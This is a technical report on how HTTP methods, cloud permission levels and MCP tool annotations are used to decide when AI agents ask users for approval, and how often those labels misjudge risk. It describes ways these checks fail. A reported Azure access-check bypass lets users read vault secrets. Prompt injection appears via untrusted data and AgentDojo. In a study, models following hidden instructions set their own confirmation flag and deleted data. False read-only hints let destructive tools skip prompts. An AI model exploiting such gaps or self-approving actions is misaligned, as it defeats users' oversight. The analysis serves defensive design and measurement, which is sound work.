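The method is even less informative when one request contains another. Azure's API Connections let applications use outside services such as a password vault, a database or Salesforce. Gulbrandsrud (2025), in *Azure's Weakest Link*, describes an undocumented operation that accepted a POST request containing a second request with its own method and path. Azure then sent the inner request to the connected service.

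Azure checked the permission for the outer POST, which required Contributor, a role that can make changes. It didn't check for the special role normally needed to read secrets from a vault, so a Contributor could read them. Gulbrandsrud also found that the operation could reach other companies' connections. Microsoft had protections in place about a week after the report and paid a $40,000 bounty.

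As with GraphQL, the outer method tells a labeller little, but here it misled the access check as well.

### When two labels count as one

Kubernetes calculates the permission a request needs from its HTTP method. If a request uses GET and needs the permission "get", the two would agree whether or not the request was harmless. For a labeller, the permission is therefore not independent evidence that the request only reads.

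Let *M* be the request's method and *A* its address, which Kubernetes uses to tell a single object from a collection. The verb *V* is then a function of the two, *V* = *g*(*M*, *A*). If *C* means that the action is consequential, it follows that

P(*C* | *M*, *A*, *V*) = P(*C* | *M*, *A*).

Someone who already knows the method and the address learns nothing more about the risk from the verb.

Google's hosted version of Kubernetes also translates the method into a Google Cloud permission when a request concerns a type of object that the customer defined, so these requests have a third label derived from the method. According to Google Cloud's *API permissions*, a GET request for one such object needs container.thirdPartyObjects.get. If a labeller settled disagreements by majority vote, the method, the verb and the Google permission would override a person's correct judgement that the request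 is dangerous, even though the three labels aren't independent.

Two protections can fail together if both depend on the HTTP method. A company might let its agent send GET requests without asking and also give the agent a read-only account, in case the first rule is wrong. If the system derives the account's permissions from HTTP methods, a harmful GET request gets past both protections. An AWS access level would be a better second check, though the method and the access level could still both be wrong if the people who chose them misunderstood the operation in the same way.

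The rest of a permission's name can add information. In Azure, "sharedKey" and "credentials" suggest a secret, whatever suffix follows them. In Kubernetes, a role that includes "secrets" deserves attention even if its only verb is "get". A script could check for a list of such words, but the list would probably not have included nodes/proxy.

A script can also find permissions that break the translation rule by comparing the permission expected from the table for each operation with the documented one. Azure's VPN key now needs an "action" permission for a GET request, and running a command through the main Kubernetes server needs "create" even if the connection opens with GET. In both cases people overrode the rule because the operation was riskier than its method suggested, so a mismatch is good evidence of risk. A match is much weaker evidence of safety, because the request for the VPN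 key matched the table until Simon reported it.

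## How do agent products apply these conventions today?

Products that let AI agents call outside software use existing labels mostly to decide when to ask the user for approval. ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot base this decision on the HTTP method. Agents that use MCP can read the developer's description of each tool, although a script often fills it in from the HTTP method. AWS has also used its access levels to prevent agents from changing anything in a customer's account.

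### The "always allow" button

A developer who adds a custom action to ChatGPT supplies an OpenAPI document and can mark any operation in it with the field x-openai-isConsequential. If the field is true, ChatGPT asks the user for confirmation before every call. If it is false, ChatGPT shows an "always allow" button, which lets the user turn off confirmation requests for that operation. If the developer omits the field, it defaults to false for GET operations and true for all others.

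So a GET request doesn't skip the prompt by default. Someone who connects a to-do list can choose "always allow" the first time ChatGPT tries to view it, but has to confirm each new item ChatGPT adds. Wrongly marking an action "false" becomes dangerous once the user has clicked "always allow", because approving one harmless call also approves later calls with different arguments.

OpenAI gives booking and paying for a hotel room as an example of a consequential action, and its sample OpenAPI document also marks updating a to-do list as consequential. The field that marks an action as consequential has only two values, so it can't show that the hotel booking deserves more thought than the to-do update. It also can't separate lookups from deletions on a GraphQL service, where both belong to one operation.

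Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, has the same default for API plugins, which connect it to outside services. It normally offers "always allow" for GET but not for POST, PATCH, PUT or DELETE, and developers can change this with the same x-openai-isConsequential field. Microsoft advises them to set the field to true for any action with side effects in the outside system, but its example sets it to false for POST /reminders, which creates a reminder. That is reasonable because an unwanted reminder does little harm, but Microsoft's general rule doesn't take severity into account.

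Copilot's prompt shows the user the data it will send to the plugin and asks whether they agree. Users can skip this prompt for GET requests by choosing "always allow", even though a GET request can also send data out. Copilot can then send a client's name or a medical condition as a search term without showing it first. Developers can prevent this by marking the search as consequential. They can also write the prompt's text, so the user sees a question about searching budgets instead of a technical name.

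ChatGPT's version of the rule may soon disappear, because OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that contain these actions, on 11 December 2026. The deadline is 11 February 2027 for customers with an approved deferral and for workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. According to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*, custom actions don't transfer automatically to plugins, the replacement, so creators have to set up and test a new connection. But Copilot's documentation still describes the field, and existing OpenAPI documents that contain it are a useful source of labels that developers chose deliberately.

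### Four hints from the server

Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had fields called tool annotations that describe a tool's behaviour. Four of them concern risk. The table is based on a post that the MCP maintainers published in March 2026.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if missing | What the agent's software might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
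| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy or overwrite something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside systems or people | True | Check the result for untrusted content |

If a server provides no hints about a tool, the agent's software should by default treat the tool as able to destroy something, unsafe to repeat and a possible source of untrusted content. The maintainers kept the hints optional so that developers could publish servers easily. However, many servers have none, and not all clients follow the defaults strictly.

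HTTP has no equivalent of destructiveHint, which separates adding something from destroying it. That distinction doesn't capture reversibility or severity. A developer could accurately set the hint to false for sending an email, since it destroys nothing, even though the email can't be taken back. Deleting a scratch file would get a warning even though little is lost.

The maintainers use the word "hint" because a server can provide false information. During the design of the fields, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. As a compromise, the specification requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. In practice, most clients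 trust any server the user has installed.

An attacker running a server has much more to gain from labeling a deletion read-only than from adding a false warning. A client could therefore reasonably act on a destructive hint from any server, but accept a read-only hint only from a trusted one.

### Filling in the hints from the HTTP method

Many MCP tools come from converters, programs that turn each operation in an OpenAPI document into a tool. The converter has to fill in the hints, but OpenAPI has no field for marking an operation as destructive. API Evangelist (2026) complains that converters therefore guess them from the HTTP method, which mostly works for telling reads from writes but not for the other hints. Idempotence is a partial exception, since the HTTP standard defines it for each method.

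rmcp-openapi's *Add support for standard MCP tool annotations*, a plan for a converter written in the Rust programming language, sets out a rule that amounts to this:

```
For each operation in the OpenAPI document, look at its method.

GET, HEAD or OPTIONS:
    readOnly = true,  destructive = false, idempotent = true
POST:
    readOnly = false, destructive = false, idempotent = false
PUT or DELETE:
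    readOnly = false, destructive = true,  idempotent = true
PATCH:
    readOnly = false, destructive = true,  idempotent = false
Any other method:
    set no hints and stop

Set openWorld = true.
```

mattt (2025), in *Add tool annotations*, added method-based hints to another converter, emcee. They follow the usual conventions for HTTP methods in web APIs. The converter adds them by default, and a user who doesn't want them can turn them off with the option "--no-annotations".

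The rmcp-openapi plan marks PUT and PATCH as destructive because they change existing data, and distinguishes them only by whether they are idempotent. It marks POST as not destructive, on the assumption that POST only creates things. That assumption is wrong for many of the APIs that use POST for everything. The request that deleted PocketOS's database was a POST, so a tool generated from that address would carry a hint that it is not destructive.

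That hint is worse than none, because software that follows MCP's defaults treats a tool with no hints as potentially destructive. By setting destructiveHint to false, the converter removes a warning the user would otherwise have seen. QUERY has the opposite problem. It isn't in the plan's list of methods, so QUERY operations get no hints and count as potentially destructive.

All the tools with hints call a web API, so the open-world hint is true for every one of them and can't help anyone tell them apart. If such a converter had generated the tools in Shavit's experiment from GET operations, the one that fetched web pages would have had the same hints as those that only read the user's files.

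A client also can't tell whether a developer set "readOnlyHint: true" after testing the tool or a script set it based on the word GET. MCP's advice about untrusted servers doesn't help, because a trustworthy server can still pass on a script's wrong guess.

StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software, instead has its developers label each action with one or more of five effects: read, write, delete, search and execute (*MCP Tool Annotations*, 2026). A program then works out the hints, marking an action as read-only if all its effects are read or search, and as destructive if any of them is delete.

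StackOne never infers idempotence. It calls the HTTP method "a poor proxy once multi-step actions and dispatch are involved". For example, an action might update a customer's address with a PUT request and then add a note to the customer's history with a POST. The PUT is safe to repeat, but repeating the whole action would add a second note. StackOne therefore leaves idempotentHint unset unless a developer fills it in, so the action counts as unsafe to repeat under MCP's default.

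The two approaches also disagree about updates:

| Action | Hints in the rmcp-openapi plan | StackOne's hints |
|---|---|---|
| Create a ticket with POST | Not destructive, not idempotent | Not destructive |
| Replace a ticket with PUT | Destructive, idempotent | Not destructive |
| Edit part of a ticket with PATCH | Destructive, not idempotent | Not destructive |
| Delete a ticket with DELETE | Destructive, idempotent | Destructive |
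| Delete a ticket with POST | Not destructive, not idempotent | Destructive |

StackOne handles the last row better because its label depends on what the action does. But it puts overwriting a ticket in the same class as creating one, although overwriting may erase the only copy of the old text. The rmcp-openapi plan is more cautious about overwriting. StackOne's "execute" effect also looks risky. Its example action, run_query, isn't destructive under the stated rule, although some database queries can delete whole tables. A developer can correct this by setting the hint directly.

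### What the hints can and cannot do

*MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how the hints affect confirmation prompts in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. If the user has chosen a permissive approval setting, Codex may run a tool marked read-only without asking. Vaughan sees the hints as a way to avoid needless prompts and says the real protection comes from a separate set of rules and a sandbox that limits what the agent can do on the user's computer. The sandbox probably can't help if the tool runs on someone else's server and deletes a record there.

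MCPProxy, a program that connects an agent to several MCP servers, sorts tools into three groups. According to MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), tools marked destructive go in the destructive group, those marked read-only go in the read group, and those with no read-only hint go in the write group. A deletion tool with no hints therefore counts as an ordinary write, although MCP's defaults would treat it as potentially destructive. If a company required confirmation only for the destructive group, the agent could run this tool without confirmation.

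The MCP maintainers also see a use for the hints in policy engines, which check each call against an organisation's rules. The hints needn't be completely reliable if the engine checks them against other information. A rule might block open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. But this rule would work badly with the converted tools described above, since they are all open-world. Once the agent accessed a private document, the rule would block them all, including those that only read the company's own records.

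The hints could also help people choose tools and understand approval prompts. When the maintainers wrote their post, no MCP client let users filter tools by hint or showed the hints in its approval prompts. The closest thing in use was a read-only mode on GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users had turned on. AWS documents a similar option, "--read-only", for the proxy that connects agents to its hosted MCP servers. It disables every tool not marked read-only, which suits a server with many narrow tools. A tool that can run any AWS operation can't accurately be marked read-only, so the option would block its lookups as well as its deletions.

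The maintainers say that annotations don't help a model resist instructions hidden in a web page and can't stop a server from violating its own annotations. Annotations also can't capture the risk of combining tools. Anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool won't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox.

Developers don't agree on whether MCP needs more hints. Those who build autonomous agents tend to see prompts as a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more detailed annotations. In March 2026 there were five open proposals for new annotations or related features. GitHub and OpenAI co-wrote one, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps when they ran MCP in their own products. Another is called secretHint, which suggests it might cover tools that return passwords.

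The maintainers propose judging each new hint partly by how it would change a client's behavior. A working group that includes Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic is also considering whether software should determine some annotations when a call is made. This would help with GraphQL requests, which differ only in their bodies.

### Read-only mode in the AWS API MCP Server

The AWS API MCP Server lets an agent run commands from AWS's command-line program. It has two safety settings, both off by default. READ_OPERATIONS_ONLY restricts the agent to read-only operations, and REQUIRE_MUTATION_CONSENT makes the server ask the user before it runs any operation that isn't read-only.

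When an agent uses a general-purpose tool such as call_aws, its software identifies only the tool's name, but the server can check which operation the call contains. The server can therefore allow a listing and prompt the user about a deletion. It does this through elicitation, an MCP feature that some clients don't support.

AWS describes READ_OPERATIONS_ONLY in two ways that don't quite match. In the list of settings, it says the server allows only operations whose access level "is not Write". Further down, it says the server checks each command against a list of known read-only actions and runs only those on it. Changes to policies and tags have their own access levels, so the first description would allow them and the second would block them.

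The table compares three possible filters: one that blocks only the exact level "Write", one that blocks any level containing "Write", and one that allows only known reads. The older entries date from when each action had a single level.

| Operation and its access level | Block exactly "Write" | Block anything containing "Write" | Allow only known reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeleteBucket: "Write" | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
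| PutBucketPolicy, older entry: "Permissions management" | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| PutBucketPolicy, current entry: "Permissions management, Write" | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| TagRole, older entry: "Tagging" | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| TagRole, current entry: "Tagging, Write" | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| GetSecretValue: "Read" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Under the older entries, the "is not Write" sentence would let an agent in read-only mode change who can open a bucket. Now that the table combines levels, the agent could do this only if "Permissions management, Write" does not count as Write. AWS says the sentence goes back at least to version 0.2.3 of the server, so it may be a description that nobody updated.

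The wording alone doesn't prove that the server ever allowed such changes. AWS also says that read-only mode disables all operations that change something, which fits the list of known reads better. The sentence is probably loosely worded, but a developer who writes a filter from it could still leave a gap. An administrator who depends on the setting can test it by turning it on and asking the server to change the policy of an empty test bucket.

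Even a filter that correctly recognises every read leaves some risk to the user's own computer, because "read-only" describes only the operation's effect at AWS. Downloading a file changes nothing in the bucket but can overwrite a local file with the same name. By default, the server restricts file paths in a command to a working folder, but it doesn't restrict paths inside other files that the command uses.

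The other risk is disclosure. AWS warns that some read-only operations can return credentials or other sensitive information that someone could use outside the server, even if the agent's account has only read permissions. For example, a read might return a key to an account that can delete files. An agent with another way to run commands could then use that key, and the server's read-only setting would not stop it. AWS also advises against connecting the server to untrusted data, such as logs containing user-written text, because it could contain instructions from an attacker.

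### Separate permissions for agents

AWS now recommends replacing this server with the AWS MCP Server, which AWS hosts. According to AWS, one reason is that the new server lets customers write separate rules for agents. It labels each request as coming through an AWS-hosted MCP server and identifies which one. The AWS service that receives the request can then use this information when it checks the account's permissions.

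This deals with a problem from 2005, when Google's Web Accelerator had the same access as the person using it. A developer can have permission to delete files while an agent using the same login does not. A company can apply a rule like this to all its accounts at once. AWS notes that MCP servers that customers run themselves don't add the two facts automatically, so their developers have to write code to mark the agent's requests.

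AWS publishes an example policy that lets an agent read files in S3 and denies it only two actions, DeleteObject and DeleteBucket. If another policy gives the user full access to S3, the agent can still use DeleteObjectVersion, which permanently removes an old version of a file, or change who can open a bucket. Because a policy lists individual actions, someone still has to decide which ones an agent should have, and AWS's access levels are an obvious place to start.

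Companies that restricted an early version of the server need to check their policies. The server used to have its own permissions, including CallReadOnlyTool, which AWS gave the access level Read, and CallReadWriteTool. A company could deny CallReadWriteTool to keep agents from making changes. AWS says these permissions no longer have any effect, so an old policy that denies CallReadWriteTool no longer stops agents from making changes.

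Kunal Parsewar, an engineer quoted by InfoQ (2026), complained that the new server has no gateway for restricting certain operations. Customers can restrict them through account permissions, but these can only allow or deny an action. The agent's own software has to recognise a deletion before it can ask the user about it.

This is harder when the agent writes a program. The AWS MCP Server has a run_script tool that runs a short Python script, which can make many AWS calls at once. YawLabs, which makes a competing server, says that by September 2026 AWS had removed call_aws, leaving run_script as the only general way to call AWS through the AWS server. AWS hasn't clearly confirmed this. Its *Understanding the MCP Server tools* lists both tools, and its record of documentation changes up to 30 September doesn't mention a removal.

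If YawLabs is right, a user who wants to know what an agent is about to do will have to read a script, even for a single lookup. Permissions still work because AWS checks each call the script makes against the account's permissions. A policy that denies the agent DeleteBucket will stop a bucket deletion even if the user approved the script without reading it.

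## How often do the inherited labels match real consequences?

No known study compares the HTTP methods or AWS access levels of a random sample of operations with what those operations do. Several studies measure part of the problem, mostly for MCP tools, but their percentages describe different things. Coverage is the share of tools that have a label, and accuracy is the share of labels that are true by their own definitions. Even an accurate label may be a poor guide to how reversible or severe an action's effects are, which matters most when deciding whether an agent should ask before acting.

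### How many tools have labels

Every operation in an OpenAPI document has a method, so missing labels are mainly a problem for MCP, where hints are optional. Two surveys of the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, give very different figures for how often these hints are provided.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examines 400 servers drawn at random from 7,258 that run on the user's own computer. Afsar tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying login details, and 195 worked. They offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no hints. Each server that offered tools had hints on all of them or none. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, 41.5% of tools lacked hints, so surveys of popular servers probably overstate how common hints are.

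Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, contacted all of the registry's 9,234 remote servers, which run on someone else's machines. Of these, 4,838 returned a list of tools, for a total of 98,291 tools, and 26.0% of the tools had no hints. But a single publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, 47.2% of the tools had no hints.

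The surveys differ by about 12 percentage points. Developers of local and remote servers may have different habits, but chance could also explain much of the difference. The largest server in Afsar's sample offers 300 tools, so whether it has hints changes the overall figure by almost 11 points.

Trofimov and Novikov found a value for destructiveHint on 65.8% of tools, but only 3.1% of all tools were marked destructive. Most of the tools with a value were marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Neither survey ran the tools to check whether their hints were true.

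### Whether anyone checks the hints

The most detailed study of dangerous MCP tools answers a different question. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, read the source code of 1,000 repositories from the registry to find out whether anything asks a person before a destructive tool runs. They call a tool destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They sorted these tools into five tiers:

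| Tier | What the server does by default | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Neither asks for confirmation nor marks the tool destructive | 70% |
| T1 | Marks the tool destructive but doesn't ask | 20% |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can give itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the agent's software can pass on the question, and otherwise goes ahead | 0.2% |
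| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain.

The T2 confirmations offer little protection. Yao and colleagues tested five low-cost models by giving them text with a hidden instruction to delete an extra note. The server required the model to set "confirm=true" before deleting anything. In 127 of 169 attempts, the model did so and deleted the note, although the hidden text didn't mention the setting.

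Two AI models assigned the tiers, and a third settled their disagreements. To check the tiers, two people labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the AI labels, and they agreed with each other on 58. They were sure whether a tool was destructive in 56 cases, and they agreed with the AI label in 51 of those. In the other five, the AI had labelled an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

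The tiers seem to measure confirmation well, but they don't show whether hints are true. A tool in T0 might have no hints or a false one.

Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of 41 open-source agent programs and developer kits. They estimate that even if all agent software asked for approval before using any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, the tool would still run without approval in 5.4% of the pairs, because it has one of those labels and its server doesn't intervene. The figure rises to at least 10.6% if it includes destructive tools that their search program missed.

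This isn't quite an error rate for the hints, because some of the reassuring ones are true under MCP's definition, which doesn't count sending a message as destructive, as Yao and colleagues do. But the calculation also includes destructive tools with no hints, so reassuring hints must be more common among the destructive tools that have hints.

The search program looked for words such as "delete" and "send" in tool names, along with other signs such as a destructive hint or a warning in the description. In 40 repositories that Yao and colleagues checked more fully, the program found 188 destructive tools but flagged only 54 of them as possibly destructive, which suggests that a word list can miss most of the tools it is meant to catch.

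For now, a wrong hint often makes no difference because most agent software ignores the hints. By default, 32 of the 41 programs and kits had no approval step for MCP tools, and a destructive hint changed nothing in 39 of the 41. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined a larger sample of 1,723 applications and found that 37.2% had a step that blocks a tool until someone approves it.

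### Descriptions that don't match the code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, tested whether developers describe their tools truthfully, though they looked at written descriptions rather than hints. They had an AI model compare each tool's description with its code. They asked it separately whether the two agreed and whether they conflicted, and a further step resolved any contradiction between its answers. On a test set of real tools, 96% of the mismatches this method reported were genuine.

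Of 17,030 tools checked, 1,907 (11.2%) didn't match their descriptions. Often the description promised a feature that didn't exist, which wastes the agent's time but may do no other harm. About a quarter of the mismatches, or 2.8% of all the tools, were mainly undeclared side effects. One tool was described as converting PDF files on the user's computer but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was supposed to repeat a message but also added a secret key to its reply.

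Developers who describe their tools wrongly probably get some hints wrong too. But the 2.8% can't be used as the missing error rate for hints, because developers might take more or less care over a true-or-false field than over a written description. When a converter fills in the field from the HTTP method, the developer may never look at it.

### Tests of web APIs

Research on web APIs is older, but much of it measures style. *Which RESTful API Design Rules Are Important* (2021) summarises several earlier studies of REST, a set of design principles for web APIs. One checked the documentation of 500 APIs against 26 features and found that developers followed the principles very unevenly. Another checked more than 78 GB of recorded web traffic against 18 rules of thumb. In a third, the APIs met only 56% to 66% of the best practices listed. *RESTRuler* (2024) reports that most such studies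 concluded that few APIs were truly RESTful. Many of the rules cover details such as the wording of addresses, so an API can break them and still keep its GET requests read-only.

Sahin and Arcuri (2026), in *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios*, tested how APIs behave using a program that sends a series of requests and compares the responses. To test DELETE, the program fetches an item, deletes it and tries to fetch it again. If the last request succeeds, the deletion didn't work.

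A program that tested 36 open-source APIs found 166 faults, but 133 were mismatches between the methods a server said it accepted and those in its OpenAPI document. On average over five runs, the program also found about 13 DELETE operations that left the item in place and about five PUT operations that weren't idempotent. In one API, repeating a PUT request added another entry to a list, so an agent that retried the request after a lost connection could create duplicates.

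None of Sahin and Arcuri's nine checks tests whether GET requests are read-only, which is the most important question for a rule that exempts GET requests. They mention having seen APIs that create things in response to GET, but give no count.

In *When POST Becomes GET*, Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo (2026) tested whether websites respond differently depending on which method a client uses. They visited 10,000 popular sites and recorded the POST requests that the pages sent. Where possible, they then sent each request again as a GET, with the data moved into the URL. They also sent a GET without the data, to rule out sites that return the same response whatever data they receive.

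On 407 sites, at least one GET request with the original POST's data produced the same result as that POST, while a GET request without the data didn't. This happened for 8.6% of the POST requests that were resent as GET. For these requests, a rule based on the method could be wrong about either the GET or the POST, because the server gives the same response to both. The matching responses don't prove that any of the GET requests changed data.

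The study also gives a rough idea of how often POST raises a false alarm. Using clues such as words in the address, Golinelli and colleagues classed 24.0% of 21,280 POST requests as searches or filters and 16.1% as analytics or tracking. Searches would probably make up a smaller share of an agent's POST requests, because the crawler didn't log in and avoided buttons that looked destructive. The analytics requests aren't all harmless, since they may send out information about the user.

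How often the labels match real consequences depends on which changes count as consequences. *Deemon* (2017), a study of forged requests on websites, found that almost every operation it observed changed data the application stored. Many of these changes only refreshed a login session, recorded a visit or updated a cache.

### From reading and writing to reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi made the most direct comparison between hints and consequences, covering the 481 of their 536 tools for which they had enough information. They converted each tool's hints into one of their five reversibility classes and compared the result with the rating they had drafted with AI help. Their figures make it possible to separate whether a tool has an effect from whether anyone can undo it.

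| | Hint says read-only | Hint doesn't say read-only |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft rating: no effect** | 280 | 23 |
| **Draft rating: some effect** | 12 | 166 |

If the draft ratings are right, the hints missed 12 of the 178 tools that have an effect (6.7%) and wrongly flagged 23 of the 303 that don't (7.6%). Ten of the 12 missed tools were in the irreversible class, which also covers disclosing information.

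The hints did much worse on reversibility. They matched the draft ratings for only 83, or half, of the 166 tools that have an effect according to both sources. The conversion treats any tool that is open-world and not read-only as irreversible, which put 132 of the 166 tools in that class. The draft ratings also classed 55% of those 132 as irreversible, but they did the same for 53% of all 166 tools, so the open-world hint added almost no information about reversibility.

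Either set of labels could be wrong. The researcher who reviewed some of the draft ratings raised nearly half of those, so the hints may miss more risks than these figures suggest. The tools also come from 14 chosen servers rather than a random sample. Converting the hints differently might give better results on reversibility, although none of the four hints covers how to undo an action.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed recorded agent runs to see which actions different rules would have stopped. In 29 runs where an attack had succeeded, they could identify the action responsible. A rule that asked before writes would have caught 18 of the 29. A second rule, which also treated web page requests as a possible leak once the agent had read any data, would have caught all 29. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the second rule would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the first. The attacks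 came from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Shavit found the same weakness, so these results do not independently confirm that finding.

Reversibility can also vary between uses of the same tool. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool for Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Undoing an ordinary commit, which saves a version, restored everything they measured. But when the commit completed a merge of two versions, the same undo command lost the record of the unfinished merge. Similarly, in their tests, Chromium and Firefox could restore unsaved text in a simple text box after a tab was closed, but Safari could not. A label saying that these actions change something would be correct in every case, but it would not show whether the change could be undone.

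There is less evidence on severity. Yao and colleagues' definition combines severity with reversibility. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) also combines them, in a four-level scale that rates tool calls by how reversible they are and how far their effects spread. On that scale, a narrow lookup and a bulk export can get different ratings even if both use the same tool.

### Twelve operations compared

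The table applies two rules to twelve real operations. The HTTP rule treats GET as harmless and all other methods as consequential. The AWS rule treats List and Read as harmless and all other access levels as consequential. The table counts an operation as consequential if a mistake would typically do medium or high harm. The severity ratings are rough judgements about ordinary use, and the arguments of a particular call could change them.

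| Operation | HTTP method | AWS access level | Can someone undo it? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out which region an S3 bucket is in | GET: correct | Read: correct | Nothing to undo | Low |
| List a company's virtual machines on AWS | POST: false alarm | List: correct | Nothing to undo | Low |
| Edit the description of an IAM role | POST: false alarm | Write: false alarm | Yes, with the old text | Low |
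| Retrieve a password from AWS Secrets Manager | POST: correct | Read: missed risk | No, but the owner can change the password | High |
| Terminate a virtual machine on AWS | POST: correct | Write: correct | No | High |
| Permanently delete an old version of an S3 file | DELETE: correct | Write: correct | No | Medium |
| Search documents in Elasticsearch | POST: false alarm | None | Nothing to undo | Low |
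| Delete a storage volume on Railway | POST: correct | None | Yes, for 48 hours | High |
| Peek at the next message in an Azure queue | GET: correct | None | Nothing to undo | Low |
| Collect the next message from an Azure queue | GET: missed risk | None | Mostly, as the message returns after 30 seconds by default | Medium |
| Fetch the shared key for a VPN in Azure | GET: missed risk | None | No, but the owner can change the key | High |
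| Run a command through the kubelet over WebSocket | GET: missed risk | None | Depends on the command | High |

Across the twelve operations, the HTTP rule misses three risks and raises three false alarms. The AWS rule misses one risk and raises one false alarm, but it applies to only six of them. On those six, the HTTP rule raises two false alarms and misses no risks.

The operations were chosen to illustrate known strengths and weaknesses of the two rules, so these counts don't estimate how often either rule fails. Three of the five GET requests were included because they cause problems. Replacing those three with ordinary lookups would remove every missed risk from the HTTP column.

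A label can also be correct by accident. POST correctly marks retrieving a password from AWS Secrets Manager as risky, but only because the service uses POST for every request.

### How to measure the rate

A study of how often the labels match real consequences would have to start with the operations that agents can call. A random sample of all API operations would be misleading because developers offer only some of them to agents. In the APIs that *From REST to MCP* (2025) examined, MCP servers offered 19.4% of the read-only operations and 10.9% of the operations that change something. Read-only operations made up about 56% of these two groups combined, but about 69% of the operations in them that agents could use.

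Researchers should choose publishers at random first and then choose operations from each, so that one publisher's template can't dominate the results. They should also record whether a person or a script chose each label. GET and Read operations need a large sample because serious effects are probably rare among them. If 1% of GET operations had serious effects, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that did.

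Next, the researchers would run each operation in a copy of the service with several sets of arguments. They would compare the stored data before and after, and record any messages, charges and outgoing network traffic. They would need to decide in advance which changes to ignore, such as log entries. Then they would try to undo the effect using only the agent's permissions, both immediately and after someone else had edited the same data.

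People would still have to judge severity and disclosure. At least two of them should rate each result independently, knowing what the operation did but not its method or access level. The researchers could also plant operations with known effects, such as a GET request that deletes a file, to see whether their tests catch these operations. Yao and colleagues ran a similar check. They altered the code of 20 tools so that they knew each tool's correct tier, and their AI coders classified all 20 correctly.

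Let *C* be 1 if an operation is consequential and 0 if it isn't, and let *L* be 1 if its label calls for caution and 0 if it doesn't. Each operation also has a weight *w*, which corrects for how likely the researchers were to choose it. Adding up over the sample gives the two error rates:

- Missed-risk rate = Σ *w* *C* (1 − *L*) / Σ *w* *C*
- False-alarm rate = Σ *w* (1 − *C*) *L* / Σ *w* (1 − *C*)

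With these weights, the rates describe operations. Describing an agent's daily work would require multiplying each weight by how often agents call the operation, which could change the results considerably. One dangerous GET operation among thousands barely affects the unadjusted rates, but it matters a great deal if agents call it every hour. The missed risks should also be broken down by reversibility and severity, since one deleted database is worse than ten delayed messages.

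Such a study would be easiest with open-source software, which researchers can copy and reset. For commercial services, they would have to use test accounts and could miss effects on the provider's side, such as a stored copy of the user's data.

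## What would a model learn from training on these labels, and how can they be corrected?

A model trained on labels taken from HTTP methods or cloud permission levels will probably learn the rule that produced them, including its mistakes. If every GET request in the training data is labeled harmless, the model can't learn from that data that a GET request for a VPN key is dangerous. Developers can reduce the problem by treating the method or permission level as one piece of evidence about an action's risk and correcting the labels before training.

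### Why the pattern of mistakes matters

If an annotator labels 10,000 operations and gets one in ten wrong at random, about 90% of the operations that return a password or key will still have the right label. A model that sees enough of them will learn that returning a secret calls for caution, though it will need more examples than if every label were right.

A rule that labels all GET requests harmless might be wrong about one operation in ten. Because it mislabels every GET request that returns a secret, more data labeled by the same rule only adds examples of the same mistake.

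As before, *C* is 1 for a consequential operation and *L* is 1 for a label that calls for caution. Let *x* be everything the model can see about the operation, and assume this is enough to determine *C*. If an annotator gets each label wrong with probability *e*, then:

- P(*L* = 1 | *x*) = 1 − *e* if *C* = 1
- P(*L* = 1 | *x*) = *e* if *C* = 0

As long as *e* is below one half, the more common label is correct, so a model that learns it will be right. Under the HTTP rule, P(*L* = 1 | *x*) is 0 for every GET request and 1 for every other request, whatever the value of *C*, so the model that fits these labels best copies the rule.

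Machine learning researchers use the term systematic label noise for labelling mistakes that depend on an example's features. A related problem is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy clue that happens to predict the label. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach. The cow pictures are labelled correctly, so a classifier that looks at the animal can also score well. Labels based on the HTTP method are worse, because a model that reads only the method gets a perfect score, while a model that judged consequences correctly would be marked wrong wherever the label is wrong.

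This is an inference from how training works, not from an experiment with HTTP labels. The effect may be weaker in practice because a language model will have learned a good deal about passwords and deletions before this training starts.

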